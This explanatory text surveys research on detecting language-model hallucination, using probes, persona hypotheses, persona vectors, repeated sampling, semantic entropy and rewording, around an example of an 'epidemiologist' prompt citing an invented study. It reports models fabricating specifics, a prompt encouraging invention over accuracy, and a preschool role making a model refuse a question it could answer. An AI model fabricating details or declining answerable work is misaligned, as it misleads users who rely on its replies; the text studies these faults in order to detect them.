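Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) found a similar mismatch in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, where they sampled 30 answers per question. Using a probe to choose among the answers raised the accuracy of a version of Mistral on TriviaQA by 30 to 40 points for some kinds of error, including questions that the model usually got wrong but sometimes got right. Accuracy on such questions starts low by definition, so the gain for ordinary questions is much smaller.

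Orgad and colleagues' probes also transferred poorly between tasks. A probe trained on one task rarely did better on another than a check of the output probabilities, except when both tasks needed similar skills, such as recalling facts. The researchers conclude that models encode truthfulness in several distinct ways, each tied to a skill. A probe trained on trivia may therefore be unreliable for medical references.

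A probe may also pick up something other than truth. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* that internal activity mainly reflects whether a network is recalling learned associations. False answers that rest on strong associations then produce internal activity much like that of correct answers, and standard detection methods miss them. Other false answers form a distinct cluster and are easier to detect. If the epidemiologist credited a famous asthma researcher with a paper that researcher never wrote, a probe might well miss the error.

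### The truthful-persona hypothesis

An expert role might improve accuracy by leading the network to imitate more reliable sources in its training data. In *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) propose a mechanism that would allow this. Truthful sources, such as major newspapers and health agencies, share features like a formal style and agreement on certain facts. A network could learn to group these sources into a "truthful persona", infer from the context whether such a source is likely to be writing, and continue the text accordingly.

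The hypothesis amounts to a weighted average:

P(right answer) = P(truthful persona) × P(right | truthful) + P(untruthful persona) × P(right | untruthful)

Suppose a question concerns a popular myth, and a truthful persona would answer it correctly 90 percent of the time and an untruthful one 20 percent. If the context makes the truthful persona 30 percent likely, the answer will be right 41 percent of the time. If an expert voice makes the truthful persona 80 percent likely, the answer will be right 76 percent of the time, without any further training.

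Joshi and colleagues tested this with Alpaca, an early chat model, on TruthfulQA, the questions about common misconceptions that Lin, Hilton and Evans used for the "Professor Smith" prompt. They trained a probe on the network's activity while it processed the question, before it had generated any of the answer. The probe predicted whether the answer would be truthful with an F1 score of about 65 percent (F1 combines missed cases and false alarms) and an accuracy of up to about 70 percent. That is only a little above chance, since Alpaca's answers were untruthful about 61 percent of the time and predicting "untruthful" for every question would be right that often.

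They then fine-tuned the model (trained it further) on truthful answers to 80 percent of the questions and tested it on the rest. The topics were unrelated, so the training answers couldn't supply the facts needed for the test. The table gives the percentage of truthful answers, including those to a second set of questions about misconceptions from the BigBench collection.

| Fine-tuning data | TruthfulQA, automatic judge | TruthfulQA, human judges | BigBench, human judges |
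|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.0 | 31.7 | 54.2 |
| Truthful answers | 74.4 | 58.0 | 59.4 |
| Untruthful answers | 9.8 | 6.7 | 30.7 |
| TriviaQA | 24.4 | 15.2 | 45.3 |
| MS MARCO (ordinary search questions) | 37.8 | 21.3 | 49.2 |

Practice at answering questions probably doesn't explain the rise from 39 to 74 percent, because training on TriviaQA or MS MARCO didn't help. But many TruthfulQA questions contain a false assumption, so "no" is often right, and the model might have learned mainly to contradict the questioner. On BigBench, truthful training added only five points, well within the margin of error of about ten. Untruthful training clearly carried over to both sets.

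The researchers also tried placing truthful examples in the context, which is closer to what a role prompt does. Twenty examples substantially increased truthfulness, while ten did not.

A controlled test trained small networks from scratch on equations written by invented sources. Each operator had a true meaning and a false one. For example, an operator's true meaning might be addition, so that applying it to 3 and 2 gives 5, while sources using the false meaning subtracted and wrote 1. In one version of the data, some sources were truthful about nearly every operator and others about almost none. In another, each source was truthful about a different subset of operators, so there was no truthful group to learn.

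The researchers then tested sources on an operator they had never used in the data. When the data contained a truthful group, the network continued a truthful source's equations with true answers. Without such a group, it gave false answers even for the source that had been truthful about every other operator. Before the network wrote either answer, probes could recover the true one from its activity in 92 to 100 percent of cases and the false one in 79 to 96 percent. Both rates were far higher than the rate for the answer to an unrelated operation. The network had apparently computed both answers and then selected the one that fit the source.

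This best case for an expert role depends on the model having a right answer to select. Joshi and colleagues restrict their hypothesis to falsehoods that the training data support, and explicitly exclude content that models fabricate. If the network has stored nothing about a study's sample size, its chance of giving the right number might be 0.1 percent under either persona. The formula's weighted average is then also 0.1 percent, however truthful the persona. An epidemiologist persona could therefore help the model avoid a myth about asthma but still leave it to guess a sample size, such as 4,812 children.

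They also note that their experiments show only that some feature separates truthful sources from others. That feature could be superficial. If it is mostly formal style, an expert voice could activate it without making the content more accurate.

### When a character contradicts the facts

Later experiments have examined what happens inside a network when a role calls for false statements. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) gave Llama 3.3 70B the roles of fifteen historical characters, including Charles Darwin. They used probes trained on ordinary true and false statements to score claims that the character would have accepted but that are now known to be false, such as that light travels through a luminiferous aether.

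With a system prompt, the model identified itself as the character in every test, but its internal measure of truth changed little. For all fifteen characters, the prompt slightly raised this measure for false claims the character would have accepted, relative to similar claims the character would have rejected. Fine-tuning on 300 answers in character had little more effect. It raised the measure for the accepted false claims by only 0.05, on a scale where 0 is the average for false statements and 1 is the average for true ones. When a user asked whether the model was sure and added that many experts disagreed, the model stood by those claims only 14 percent of the time.

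More intensive training had larger effects. A pipeline called Open Character Training raised the score by 0.12, and the resulting models stood by the character's false claims 62 percent of the time. Training on bad medical advice, which can make a model's behaviour harmful in unrelated areas, raised the score for falsehoods about historical atrocities by 0.28. So the claim that a role does not change stored facts holds much better for prompts than for training.

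In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) found a direction in Gemma 3 27B's network activity that separated true from false answers to basic factual questions. They then replayed a conversation in which the model appeared to describe the spiritual power of chakras and eventually called itself a god. On questions about chakras, the direction reversed, so false answers registered as factual. The model's accuracy on those questions fell from 78 percent to zero, while its accuracy on general facts fell only from 99 to 95 percent.

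In another conversation, two copies of a model argued about whether they were conscious, and the direction flipped back and forth as the network played each side. Adding a science fiction story to the context had a much weaker effect, perhaps because the text was clearly fiction and no one had given the model a role.

None of this removed anything from the weights, so a new conversation would start again from 78 percent. But the experiment undermines the idea that a probe measures stored knowledge equally well in any context. A reading taken with a neutral prompt is therefore a safer guide to what a network has stored about a subject than one taken halfway through a long conversation in character. Sturgeon and colleagues also warn that their probes may track how plausible or coherent a statement is, and not whether the network treats it as true.

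A bare epidemiologist prompt is more like the prompts in the study by Sturgeon and colleagues than like the chakra conversation. But neither study tested invented specifics. An invented sample size differs from belief in the aether because the network has no true figure stored for it to contradict.

### How one role produced "I don't know"

A role can also make a model decline a question it can answer. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (Kauvar, 2025), Claude 3.5 Haiku was told "You are a preschool student" and then asked for the square root of 27. It replied that it didn't know and that this sounded like a problem for grown-ups. With no role, or as a graduate student, it correctly answered 3√3.

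Kauvar traced which features, the patterns of activity linked to particular concepts, had influenced the answer. The word "preschool" activated features for young children, and these activated features for speaking as a child. Together they strengthened an "I don't know" feature, which resembles the default refusal that a familiar name can turn off. Artificially strengthening one of the child-related features changed other answers too. When asked its age, the model normally replied that it was Claude, an AI, but with the feature at three times its usual strength, it replied that it was five years old.

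The difficulty of the question also mattered. A feature for hard problems was active for the square root of 27 but not for the square root of 25, which the model answered in the preschooler role. Strengthening this feature on the easier question made the model more likely to refuse. The feature was also active for 27 in the graduate student role, where the model answered anyway, so the refusal depended on both the role and the difficulty.

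An expert role might do the opposite and weaken the "I don't know" response on questions where the network has no answer. That would explain how a role could increase fabrication without changing what the network has stored. The graduate student prompt can't test this, because the model could already solve the problem. The finding also rests on a trace of a single prompt, and Anthropic's researchers ask readers to treat these updates like preliminary results a colleague shares at a lab meeting.

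### A direction for making things up

Researchers have also looked directly for a tendency to fabricate. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025), a summary of research by Chen and colleagues, describes how to find directions in a network's activity that correspond to traits such as flattery, malice and hallucination. In *Steering at the Source* (2026), Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues reuse the method and reprint its prompts.

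For hallucination, there are five pairs of system prompts. In each pair, one prompt encourages fabrication, for instance by stating that "specificity is more important than accuracy", and the other tells the model to admit what it doesn't know. The model answers the same twenty questions under each prompt, which gives 100 replies of each kind. The researchers average the network's activity over the tokens of the replies and subtract:

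v = (average activity when encouraged to fabricate) − (average activity when told to admit uncertainty)

They can then steer the model with v, as Simhi and colleagues did with a similar difference. Anthropic reports that steering towards hallucination made models invent information, which is evidence that the direction influences behaviour rather than just accompanying it. The direction can also serve as a monitor, since it was already active before the reply began in cases where the model went on to fabricate. But the system prompts in that test ranged from discouraging the trait to encouraging it, so part of the relationship between activation and fabrication may simply reflect which instruction the model received.

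Every question appears under both kinds of prompt, so the subtraction that produces v should largely cancel whatever the network's activity indicates about a question, including whether the answer is stored. That leaves the difference between filling a gap in knowledge and admitting it, along with differences in wording between the two kinds of reply, so v is unlikely to measure missing knowledge.

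Because of those differences in wording, v could mostly capture style. Izawa and colleagues found three attention heads (components that carry information between tokens) that contributed strongly to all six traits they studied, from malice to humour. When they disabled these and similar heads in other layers of a small Qwen model, the traits faded, while scores on MMLU, the multiple-choice knowledge test, stayed stable. They call these heads "style modulation heads". But hallucination didn't behave like pure style, because it was the only trait for which steering changed MMLU scores by more than half a percentage point. The researchers conclude that harmful traits partly overlap with the circuits for factual reasoning.

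Anthropic's description of hallucination as a character trait also has some support. Fine-tuning a model on wrong answers to maths problems made it fabricate in other contexts, as we would expect if hallucination were a general disposition. But "trait" may suggest something too stable, since a single sentence in the system prompt can turn hallucination on. The evidence better fits the narrower description that v represents a way of answering in which the model supplies a detail whether or not it has one stored.

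The trait's definition describes a model that fabricates "in order to appear more knowledgeable, confident, or authoritative", and several of the prompts ask for a confident or authoritative tone as well as invented facts. An expert role calls for the same tone, so using v to check the epidemiologist might give a higher reading even when every detail in the reply is correct. To separate the effect of tone from that of fabrication, researchers could compare readings for true and invented citations written in the same expert voice.

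## Testing a claim by repeated sampling

The operator of the health website can send the parent's question ten times under the same system prompt and compare the replies. This test requires only the model's text, which is usually all that the company running a commercial model returns, so few users can read the model's internal activity. If nine replies cite Tervonen and Adeyemi, the model at least cites them consistently when it writes about damp housing. If all ten cite different studies, the citation the parent received was an arbitrary one of many the model could have produced.

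The prompt and the role stay fixed, so only the random draws differ. Rewording the question or changing the role is a separate test.

### Why stored facts should agree

*SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) explains the idea with a contrast like the earlier one between Michael Jordan and the invented Michael Batkin. After "Lionel Messi is a", the word "footballer" has a high probability, but after "John Smith is a", the probability is spread over many professions, so any single draw is likely to be wrong.

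If the possible answers have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, two independent replies agree with probability p₁² + p₂² + … This is 82 percent when one answer has a probability of 90 percent and another has 10, and 1 percent when a hundred answers have 1 percent each. A stored fact concentrates the probability on one answer, so it should produce agreement. Inferring a stored fact from agreement is less reliable, because a popular myth or a strong default guess also concentrates probability.

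In *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) asked several models each question in SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, 100 times at a temperature of 1. They then took the most frequent answer to each question. For every model, answers that recurred more often were more likely to be right. For o1-preview, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, frequency roughly matched accuracy, so an answer that appeared in 70 of 100 replies was right about 70 percent of the time. They counted two answers as the same only if their text matched, which works for a name or a date but not for whole sentences.

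### SelfCheckGPT

Manakul and colleagues designed their method for longer text. The version that worked best has four steps:

1. The model writes the reply that needs checking, at a temperature of 0.
2. The same model writes 20 more replies to the same prompt, at a temperature of 1.
3. For each sentence of the first reply, a language model reads each of the 20 others and answers whether it supports the sentence. "Yes" counts as 0, "no" as 1 and anything else as 0.5.
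4. The average of these 20 numbers is the sentence's score.

If 3 of the 20 replies support the sentence about Tervonen and Adeyemi and 17 do not, the sentence scores 0.85. A sentence that no other reply supports scores 1, the maximum.

To test the method, the researchers had GPT-3 write 238 passages in the style of Wikipedia, most of them about people. They labelled all 1,908 sentences by hand and found that 27 percent were accurate. The table shows how well several methods found the false sentences and the true ones. Each score combines precision (the share of flagged sentences that the method flagged correctly) with recall (the share of the sentences it should have flagged that it did flag), and a perfect score is 100.

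| Method | Finding false sentences | Finding true sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | 73.0 | 27.0 |
| GPT-3's own token probabilities, best variant | 87.5 | 54.0 |
| Rarest word in the sentence, counted across the samples | 85.6 | 58.5 |
| SelfCheckGPT, best version | 93.4 | 67.1 |
| The same check against the real Wikipedia paragraph | 93.6 | 73.1 |

The score of 93.4 is less impressive than it looks, because flagging sentences at random would score 73. Even so, twenty replies from GPT-3 itself were almost as useful for finding false sentences as a real encyclopedia entry. The method scored lower, at 53.2, on the harder task of finding completely wrong sentences in passages that were not entirely invented. Chance scored 29.7 on that task, and the check against Wikipedia scored 65.3. The epidemiologist's reply is this kind of mixed passage, with a true statement about damp housing next to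 an invented study.

Testing by repeated sampling can be simple. The rarest-word method ignores meaning and looks only for a word, perhaps "4,812", that hardly ever appears in the other replies. However, the samples have to come from the model under test. When the researchers judged GPT-3's sentences by the average token probabilities of another model, LLaMA, the score for false sentences was 75.4, barely above chance.

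### Semantic entropy

Two replies can use different words for the same answer. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) gives the hypothetical example of a model that, when asked for the capital of France, answers "Paris" half the time, "It's Paris" 40 percent of the time and "London" 10 percent of the time. A method that compares only the wording counts three different answers, although they have only two meanings.

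Semantic entropy measures the spread over meanings. The program first samples several answers to the same prompt. It then groups them by mutual entailment, which means that two answers go in the same group if each logically implies the other, given the question. Another language model usually makes this judgment. Finally, the program adds up the probability p of each group and computes

semantic entropy = −Σ p ln p

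where the sum runs over all the groups. The result is zero if every answer has the same meaning, and it rises as the answers spread over more meanings. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. In the example of the French capital, treating the three strings as separate answers gives 0.94 nats, while grouping "Paris" with "It's Paris" gives 0.33.

A simpler version, discrete semantic entropy, needs only the text of the replies and uses the share of samples in each group as p. Suppose the operator asks the epidemiologist ten times in what year Tervonen and Adeyemi published their study, and receives these answers:

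| Year | Samples | p | −p ln p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 3 | 0.3 | 0.361 |
| 2009 | 2 | 0.2 | 0.322 |
| 2014 | 2 | 0.2 | 0.322 |
| 2008 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.230 |
| 2012 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.230 |
| 2016 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.230 |
| Total | 10 | 1.0 | 1.70 |

An entropy of 1.70 nats is equivalent to about 5.5 equally common answers, since e^1.70 ≈ 5.5. If nine of the ten answers had been 2011 and one 2012, the entropy would have been about 0.33, as in the grouped example about Paris. The highest possible entropy for ten samples is ln 10, or about 2.30, which occurs when every answer is different.

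Ten samples give only a rough estimate of how often a model gives each answer. An alternative answer with a probability of 5 percent is missing from all ten samples about 60 percent of the time, because 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60. Ten unanimous answers therefore don't prove that the model always gives that answer.

The grouping can also go wrong. Farquhar and colleagues describe a question about when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. Some answers were "1 October 1998" and others just "1998". The full date implies the year but not the reverse, so the program put them in separate groups and wrongly predicted a confabulation.

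### What the original experiments found

Kuhn and colleagues tested semantic entropy on OPT, an older open model from Meta, using 8,000 questions from TriviaQA and no supporting text. The ten answers sampled for each question had an average of 1.89 different meanings when the model got the question right and 3.89 when it got the question wrong.

The usual score for such methods is AUROC, the probability that a method assigns more uncertainty to a randomly chosen wrong answer than to a randomly chosen right one. A useless method scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1. Semantic entropy scored 0.83 on the trivia questions, and counting the different meanings scored 0.79.

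Farquhar and colleagues extended the test to six chat models and five sets of questions, on subjects including trivia, life sciences and simple maths problems. They sampled ten answers at a temperature of 1 and used the entropy to predict whether a separate answer, generated at a temperature of 0.1, was wrong. Averaged over all 30 combinations of model and question set, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy over exact wording. They also tried showing the model its own sampled answers and asking whether the main one was true, which scored 0.698.

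A score of 0.79 means that when a right answer is paired with a wrong one, the wrong one looks more certain about one time in five. Some of those wrong answers are stable mistakes, which the method isn't designed to detect, so Farquhar and colleagues regard the score as a lower bound on how well it detects confabulations. But a stable mistake is as harmful as a confabulation to a parent deciding whether to trust a reply.

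### Splitting a long reply into claims

An expert's reply contains many claims, and a second sample may differ in structure as well as in facts. One reply may begin with mould and another with ventilation, so comparing whole paragraphs finds differences unrelated to missing knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues solve this in five steps, shown here with the epidemiologist's reply.

1. A language model splits the reply into single claims, such as "The study followed 4,812 children" and "Asthma was 37 percent more common in damp homes."
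2. For each claim, a model writes six questions that the claim could answer, without giving the detail away. One might be "How many children took part?"
3. The original model answers each question three times. The prompt contains the user's question and the reply up to that point.
4. A program computes the semantic entropy of the three new answers together with the original claim.
5. The average over the six questions is the claim's score.

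A reply with twelve claims needs 12 × 6 × 3 = 216 short answers. Three answers of "unknown" would agree perfectly, so the procedure gives a claim the maximum entropy if more than half of the answers contain words like "unknown" or "not available".

Farquhar and colleagues applied this procedure to biographies that GPT-4 wrote of 21 people who have Wikipedia pages but little other coverage online. The biographies contained 150 claims, of which 45 were false. Semantic entropy detected the false claims better than asking GPT-4 directly whether each claim was likely to be true. The test was small, and the researchers attribute most of the procedure's errors to poorly targeted questions.

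When the model is asked how many children took part, the prompt already contains the earlier sentence about Tervonen and Adeyemi, so getting the same number each time can't show that the study exists. The study's existence has to be tested separately. If the number also appears earlier in the reply, the model can copy it, so agreement isn't evidence of what is stored in the weights.

*Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) uses a shorter method. Its program sorts 25 new replies by whether they support a claim, contradict it or do neither, and computes the entropy over these three groups. If all 25 replies contradict the claim, the entropy is zero, the same as if all 25 support it, because the replies form a single group either way. The SelfCheckGPT score would be 1 in the first case and 0 in the second. Anyone using entropy on a single claim should therefore also check which group the replies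 fall into.

### Tests on newer models

The early experiments used models that are long out of date. Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026), in *Why Don't You Know?*, compared 16 methods on four open models and GPT-4.1. They scored each method by how much accuracy improved when the answers it rated most uncertain were thrown out, with 0 for random choices and 1 for perfect ones. On 539 clear questions with one right answer each, semantic entropy averaged 0.589. The best method, the related semantic density, reached 0.644, and asking the model to state its confidence reached 0.611. Agreement between samples was therefore still informative on these models, but it had no clear advantage over asking the model how confident it was.

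Reasoning models write out a long chain of steps before they answer, and may consider and reject several answers along the way. A single reply can therefore reflect some of the uncertainty that would otherwise show up only across several replies. Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (*How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, 2026) tested three open reasoning models on 17 tasks. They measured agreement as the share of samples that gave the most common answer, had the model state its confidence in each answer, and averaged the two measures to get a combined signal. The table shows AUROC.

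| Subject | Agreement, 8 samples | Stated confidence, 8 samples | Combined, 2 samples | Combined, 8 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.794 | 0.814 | 0.842 | 0.884 |
| Science and engineering | 0.755 | 0.783 | 0.802 | 0.820 |
| Humanities, law and business | 0.713 | 0.726 | 0.749 | 0.770 |

Two samples with stated confidence did better than eight samples without it. Each sample could run to 60,000 tokens, so using fewer saves compute. Stated confidence generally did better than agreement, but in law, with eight samples, it scored 0.594 and agreement scored 0.668.

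These results apply only loosely to invented citations. Most of the tasks were multiple-choice exams, where a model can easily guess the same option several times. A study's sample size has thousands of plausible values, so repeated guesses are much less likely to agree by luck.

*Enhancing Hallucination Detection via Future Context* (2025) reports that extra samples improved detection for Llama 3.1 but made little difference for Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5. Comparing answers more accurately may help more than adding samples. In *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026) argue that the main weakness of these methods is the step that decides whether two answers state the same fact. They trained a small model for this step and put it into existing methods, which improved the results in 120 of 126 comparisons.

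Agreement between samples can also perform much worse than it did in the original experiments. On the benchmark built for *BEACON* (2026), semantic entropy scored only 0.595 and approximations of SelfCheckGPT scored 0.579, while the best run of BEACON, which combines 31 signals, scored 0.825. BEACON's developers made the benchmark, so it is likely to favour their method, and the gap is probably smaller elsewhere.

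### Cheaper versions

Repeated sampling multiplies the computation needed for each answer. *Decoding Memories* (2025) reduces this by reusing computation that the samples share, which made sampling up to three times faster without worsening detection.

*Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) describes a method that needs repeated sampling only during training. The researchers compute semantic entropy in the usual way for many questions, then train a probe to predict it from the network's internal activity during a single reply. The signal was present even before the model generated its first token. These probes also worked better on new kinds of question than probes trained directly on whether answers were right. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) cites later work by Han and colleagues, who built probes for long answers.

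Such a probe needs access to the model's internal activity, so the website's operator could use it only with an open model. It also misses the errors that entropy misses. If a model repeats a falsehood in every sample, the entropy is zero, so a probe that predicts entropy perfectly won't flag it.

### When false details pass

Common myths are the clearest case of a model giving the same false answer across samples. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) applied semantic entropy to TruthfulQA, a set of questions about popular misconceptions, with five samples per question. Wrong answers had slightly higher average entropy than right ones (0.115 against 0.060), but the AUROC was only 0.58. Probes trained to detect correct answers scored between 0.77 and 0.92 on the same questions.

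Models also repeat mistakes on questions they can answer, as the confident errors measured by Simhi and colleagues show. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) tests several signals, including Semantic Energy, a method by Ma and colleagues that addresses this problem. Semantic Energy uses the model's raw token scores, before they are converted into probabilities. These scores can differ between questions even when all the sampled answers to each question are identical.

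A low temperature can by itself make samples agree. In the earlier example, the figure of 37 percent had a 50 percent chance of appearing at a temperature of 1, so the chance of ten samples all giving it is 0.5¹⁰, or about one in a thousand. At a temperature of 0.2, the figure's probability rises to about 92 percent, and the chance of ten matching answers rises to about 43 percent. Too high a temperature makes the model vary even facts it has stored. Kuhn and colleagues got the best results at 0.5, and Farquhar and colleagues used 1. A user who can't see the temperature setting can't tell how strongly ten matching replies support a claim.

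Post-training can narrow the range of answers in a similar way, and the effect remains when the temperature is 1. *The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared base and post-trained versions of five open models on 22,267 factual questions. In all five, the post-trained version gave many more near-certain wrong answers (those with an average token probability of at least 0.95). The exact counts differ between the paper's tables, so the direction of the change is more reliable than its size. In one series of models built on Llama 3.1, the entropy of the first token fell from 3.63 nats in the base model (equivalent to about 38 equally likely tokens) to 1.94 nats (about 7) after three stages of post-training.

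The researchers then took a sample of these near-certain errors and asked the questions again. The table gives the results for Mistral-7B.

| Temperature | Same wrong answer | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 94.2% | 1.2% |
| 0.7 | 68.4% | 7.1% |
| 1.0 | 44.1% | 12.4% |

Huang and colleagues tested only answers that the model gave with a probability of at least 0.95. Among these, agreement over ten samples hardly separated right from wrong, with an AUROC of 0.535 for Mistral and 0.516 for a Qwen model. Farquhar and colleagues found agreement more useful, but they tested all answers. Their models had all gone through post-training and included a version of Mistral. Selecting only high-probability answers removes most of the variation that an agreement test relies on. Together, the two results suggest that agreement is good at picking out uncertain answers but nearly useless for telling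 which confident answers are right.

The network's internal activity still differed between right and wrong answers when both were near-certain. Probes trained on an equal mix of the two had an AUROC of about 0.77 to 0.82 in the middle and later layers of post-trained versions of Mistral. Someone with access to the model's internal activity can therefore recover some of the information that sampling misses.

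### When stored details fail

Sampled answers can differ because a question has several right answers, not only because the model lacks the information. Goloburda and colleagues rewrote their questions to have several right answers, for example by asking for one of the two main factions in the English Civil War. A model that has stored both may give the Royalists in one reply and the Parliamentarians in the next. On these questions, semantic entropy's score fell from 0.589 to 0.429. Every other method also did worse, and stated confidence fell the most, from 0.611 to 0.262.

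The parent's question has the same weakness. Many real studies deal with damp housing and asthma, so a model that remembered them well could cite a different one each time. Ten different citations would look like confabulation even if all ten were correct. The operator can avoid this by picking one cited study and asking for a detail with a single right answer, such as the year or the number of children.

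Models recall some stored facts unreliably. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) found many correct answers with low certainty, even on questions where the model had shown that it knew the answer. This fits the evidence that recall is a matter of degree. A model might give a weakly stored sample size correctly in four replies out of ten and give wrong numbers in the other six.

### How much a pass is worth

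Whether a passing detail deserves belief depends on how often fabricated details pass as well, and on how likely the detail was to be encoded in the first place. Suppose, for illustration, that 90 percent of encoded details pass the test and 20 percent of fabricated ones do. If 40 percent of the details were encoded beforehand, Bayes' rule gives

P(encoded | pass) = (0.4 × 0.9) / (0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.2) = 0.36 / 0.48 = 75%

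If only 10 percent were encoded, the same calculation gives 0.09 / 0.27, or about 33 percent. The test is equally good in both cases, but most of the details that pass in the second case are fabricated.

The first case might be the title of a well-known paper, and the second the sample size of an obscure one. Niimi's results on citation counts suggest a large difference between such details. An operator who tests a whole reference should therefore expect a stable title to be stronger evidence of accuracy than a stable page number.

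The share of fabricated details that pass matters just as much, and a low temperature or post-training that narrows the range of the model's outputs will raise it. The table shows the probability that a passing detail is encoded if that share is 60 percent instead of 20.

| Fabricated details that pass | 40% encoded beforehand | 10% encoded beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 75% | 33% |
| 60% | 50% | 14% |

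More samples can't fix this. A hundred replies show more precisely how often the model gives each answer, but if it has a strong default of "37 percent", the hundredth reply will repeat that figure just as the tenth did. The operator also can't count matching replies as independent evidence, because they all come from the same weights and prompt.

The calculation also leaves out falsehoods that the model learned from its training data. Suppose that 40 percent of the details are encoded facts, 50 percent are fabricated and 10 percent are learned falsehoods, and that the learned falsehoods pass as often as the facts do. The probability that a passing detail is an encoded fact is then 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.10 + 0.09), or about 65 percent instead of 75.

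Failing the test is somewhat stronger evidence than passing it, at least with the first set of rates. A pass multiplies the odds that a detail is encoded by 0.9 / 0.2 = 4.5, while a failure divides them by 0.8 / 0.1 = 8. If 40 percent of the details tested are encoded, only about 8 percent of those that fail are. The operator could reasonably delete a sample size that changes from reply to reply, but would still have to look up one that stays the same.

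## Testing a claim by rewording, changed roles and indirect questions

The operator's ten replies all come from the same prompt, so if something in that prompt makes a wrong answer likely, all ten can contain it. Rewording the question or changing the role shows whether the answer depends on the prompt.

In *SAC3*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) asked a chat model "Is 3691 a prime number?" It said no in every sample, although 3691 is prime. It answered correctly when asked "Is the number 3691 prime?" and when given two other wordings. The epidemiologist might likewise say 4,812 every time because one phrasing of the question happens to produce that number, while another would produce 3,940.

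### Agreement between wordings

Suppose the operator asks for the study's sample size in six ways, each in a new conversation. Each question includes the authors' names and the year but not the sample size. The model uses greedy decoding, so only the wording varies.

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| How many children took part in Tervonen and Adeyemi's 2011 study of damp housing? | 4,812 |
| What was the sample size of Tervonen and Adeyemi's 2011 study of damp housing? | 4,812 |
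| How large was the cohort in Tervonen and Adeyemi's 2011 study of damp housing? | 4,812 |
| Tervonen and Adeyemi studied damp housing in 2011. How many children did they follow? | 3,940 |
| State the number of children in the 2011 damp housing study by Tervonen and Adeyemi. | 3,940 |
| In Tervonen and Adeyemi (2011), on damp housing, how many children were there? | 5,206 |

With n wordings there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs of answers to compare, and the score is

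agreement = (pairs with the same answer) / (n(n − 1)/2)

Six wordings make 15 pairs of answers. The three answers of 4,812 contribute three matching pairs and the two answers of 3,940 contribute one, so the agreement is 4/15, or about 27 percent. If five of the six answers had been 4,812, agreement would have been 10/15, or about 67 percent.

If the operator can't switch off random sampling, two answers may differ by chance. The operator should ask each question several times and calculate how often answers agree within the same wording and between different wordings. If answers to the same wording agree 90 percent of the time and answers to different wordings agree 27 percent of the time, the answer depends on the wording. If both figures are 27 percent, repeating the same wording would have revealed the same inconsistency.

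### Early measurements

The score comes from Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*. They assembled 328 sentence patterns for 38 kinds of fact, such as where a person was born or which network first showed a television series. They tested BERT and similar models, which fill in blanks in sentences and are much smaller than today's chat models. A consistent model should name the same network after "Homeland premiered on" as after "Homeland originally aired on".

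BERT-large, the most consistent model, gave matching answers for 61 percent of pairs. It completed the standard wording correctly for 48 percent of facts, but every wording correctly for only about 30 percent. These figures probably overstate the models' performance, because the researchers limited the models to a list of suitable answers for each kind of fact.

Elazar and colleagues also separated the facts that a model got right under at least one wording from those it never did. BERT-large's agreement was 65 percent for the first group and 48 percent for the second. Agreement is therefore some evidence of stored knowledge, but in these models it was weak evidence about any single fact.

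For comparison, a trivial program that always gave the most common answer for each kind of fact had 100 percent agreement and 23 percent accuracy. Similarly, if "37 percent" is the epidemiologist's default for any increase in risk, the epidemiologist will repeat it when the question is reworded, whether or not it is correct.

### Varying the question and the model

SAC3 combines rewording with a second model. It has three stages:

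1. A language model writes ten questions that mean the same as the original. It then compares each one with the original and discards any whose meaning has changed.
2. The model under test answers the reworded questions. A second model, the verifier, answers both the original question and the reworded ones.
3. A language model compares each new question and answer with the original question and answer. A match scores 0 and a mismatch 1.

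The last stage compares whole question-answer pairs because different words can express the same claim. For example, answering "no" to "Does 3691 have other factors?" agrees with answering "yes" to "Is 3691 prime?"

The final score is

Z = Z_Q + λ(Z_M + Z_QM)

where Z_Q is the average mismatch when the tested model answers the reworded questions, Z_M is the verifier's mismatch on the original question, and Z_QM is its average mismatch on the reworded ones. The weight λ is normally 1. Suppose that seven of ten rewordings give a sample size other than 4,812, and that the verifier never gives 4,812. Then Z = 0.7 + (1 + 1) = 2.7, close to the maximum of 3.

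Zhang and colleagues tested the method on answers from GPT-3.5. The table shows AUROC on the prime and senator questions, using sets in which half the answers were false, and on two sets of open questions. The last column gives results with Guanaco-33B as the verifier.

| Questions | Repeated sampling | Rewording | Rewording and verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this number prime? | 0.659 | 0.994 | Not reported |
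| Did a senator from this state attend this college? | 0.561 | 0.997 | Not reported |
| HotpotQA | 0.742 | 0.813 | 0.870 |
| Natural Questions | 0.705 | 0.772 | 0.772 |

The near-perfect scores deserve some suspicion. Every number in the first set was prime, so the right answer was always "yes", and the researchers supplied the false answers, which were always "no". A model that said "yes" to any reworded question about primes would score perfectly without knowing anything about the numbers. The senator questions have the same weakness, since the right answer was always "no". The gains of about seven points on open questions better show what rewording adds. Most of the benefit came from the first five rewordings.

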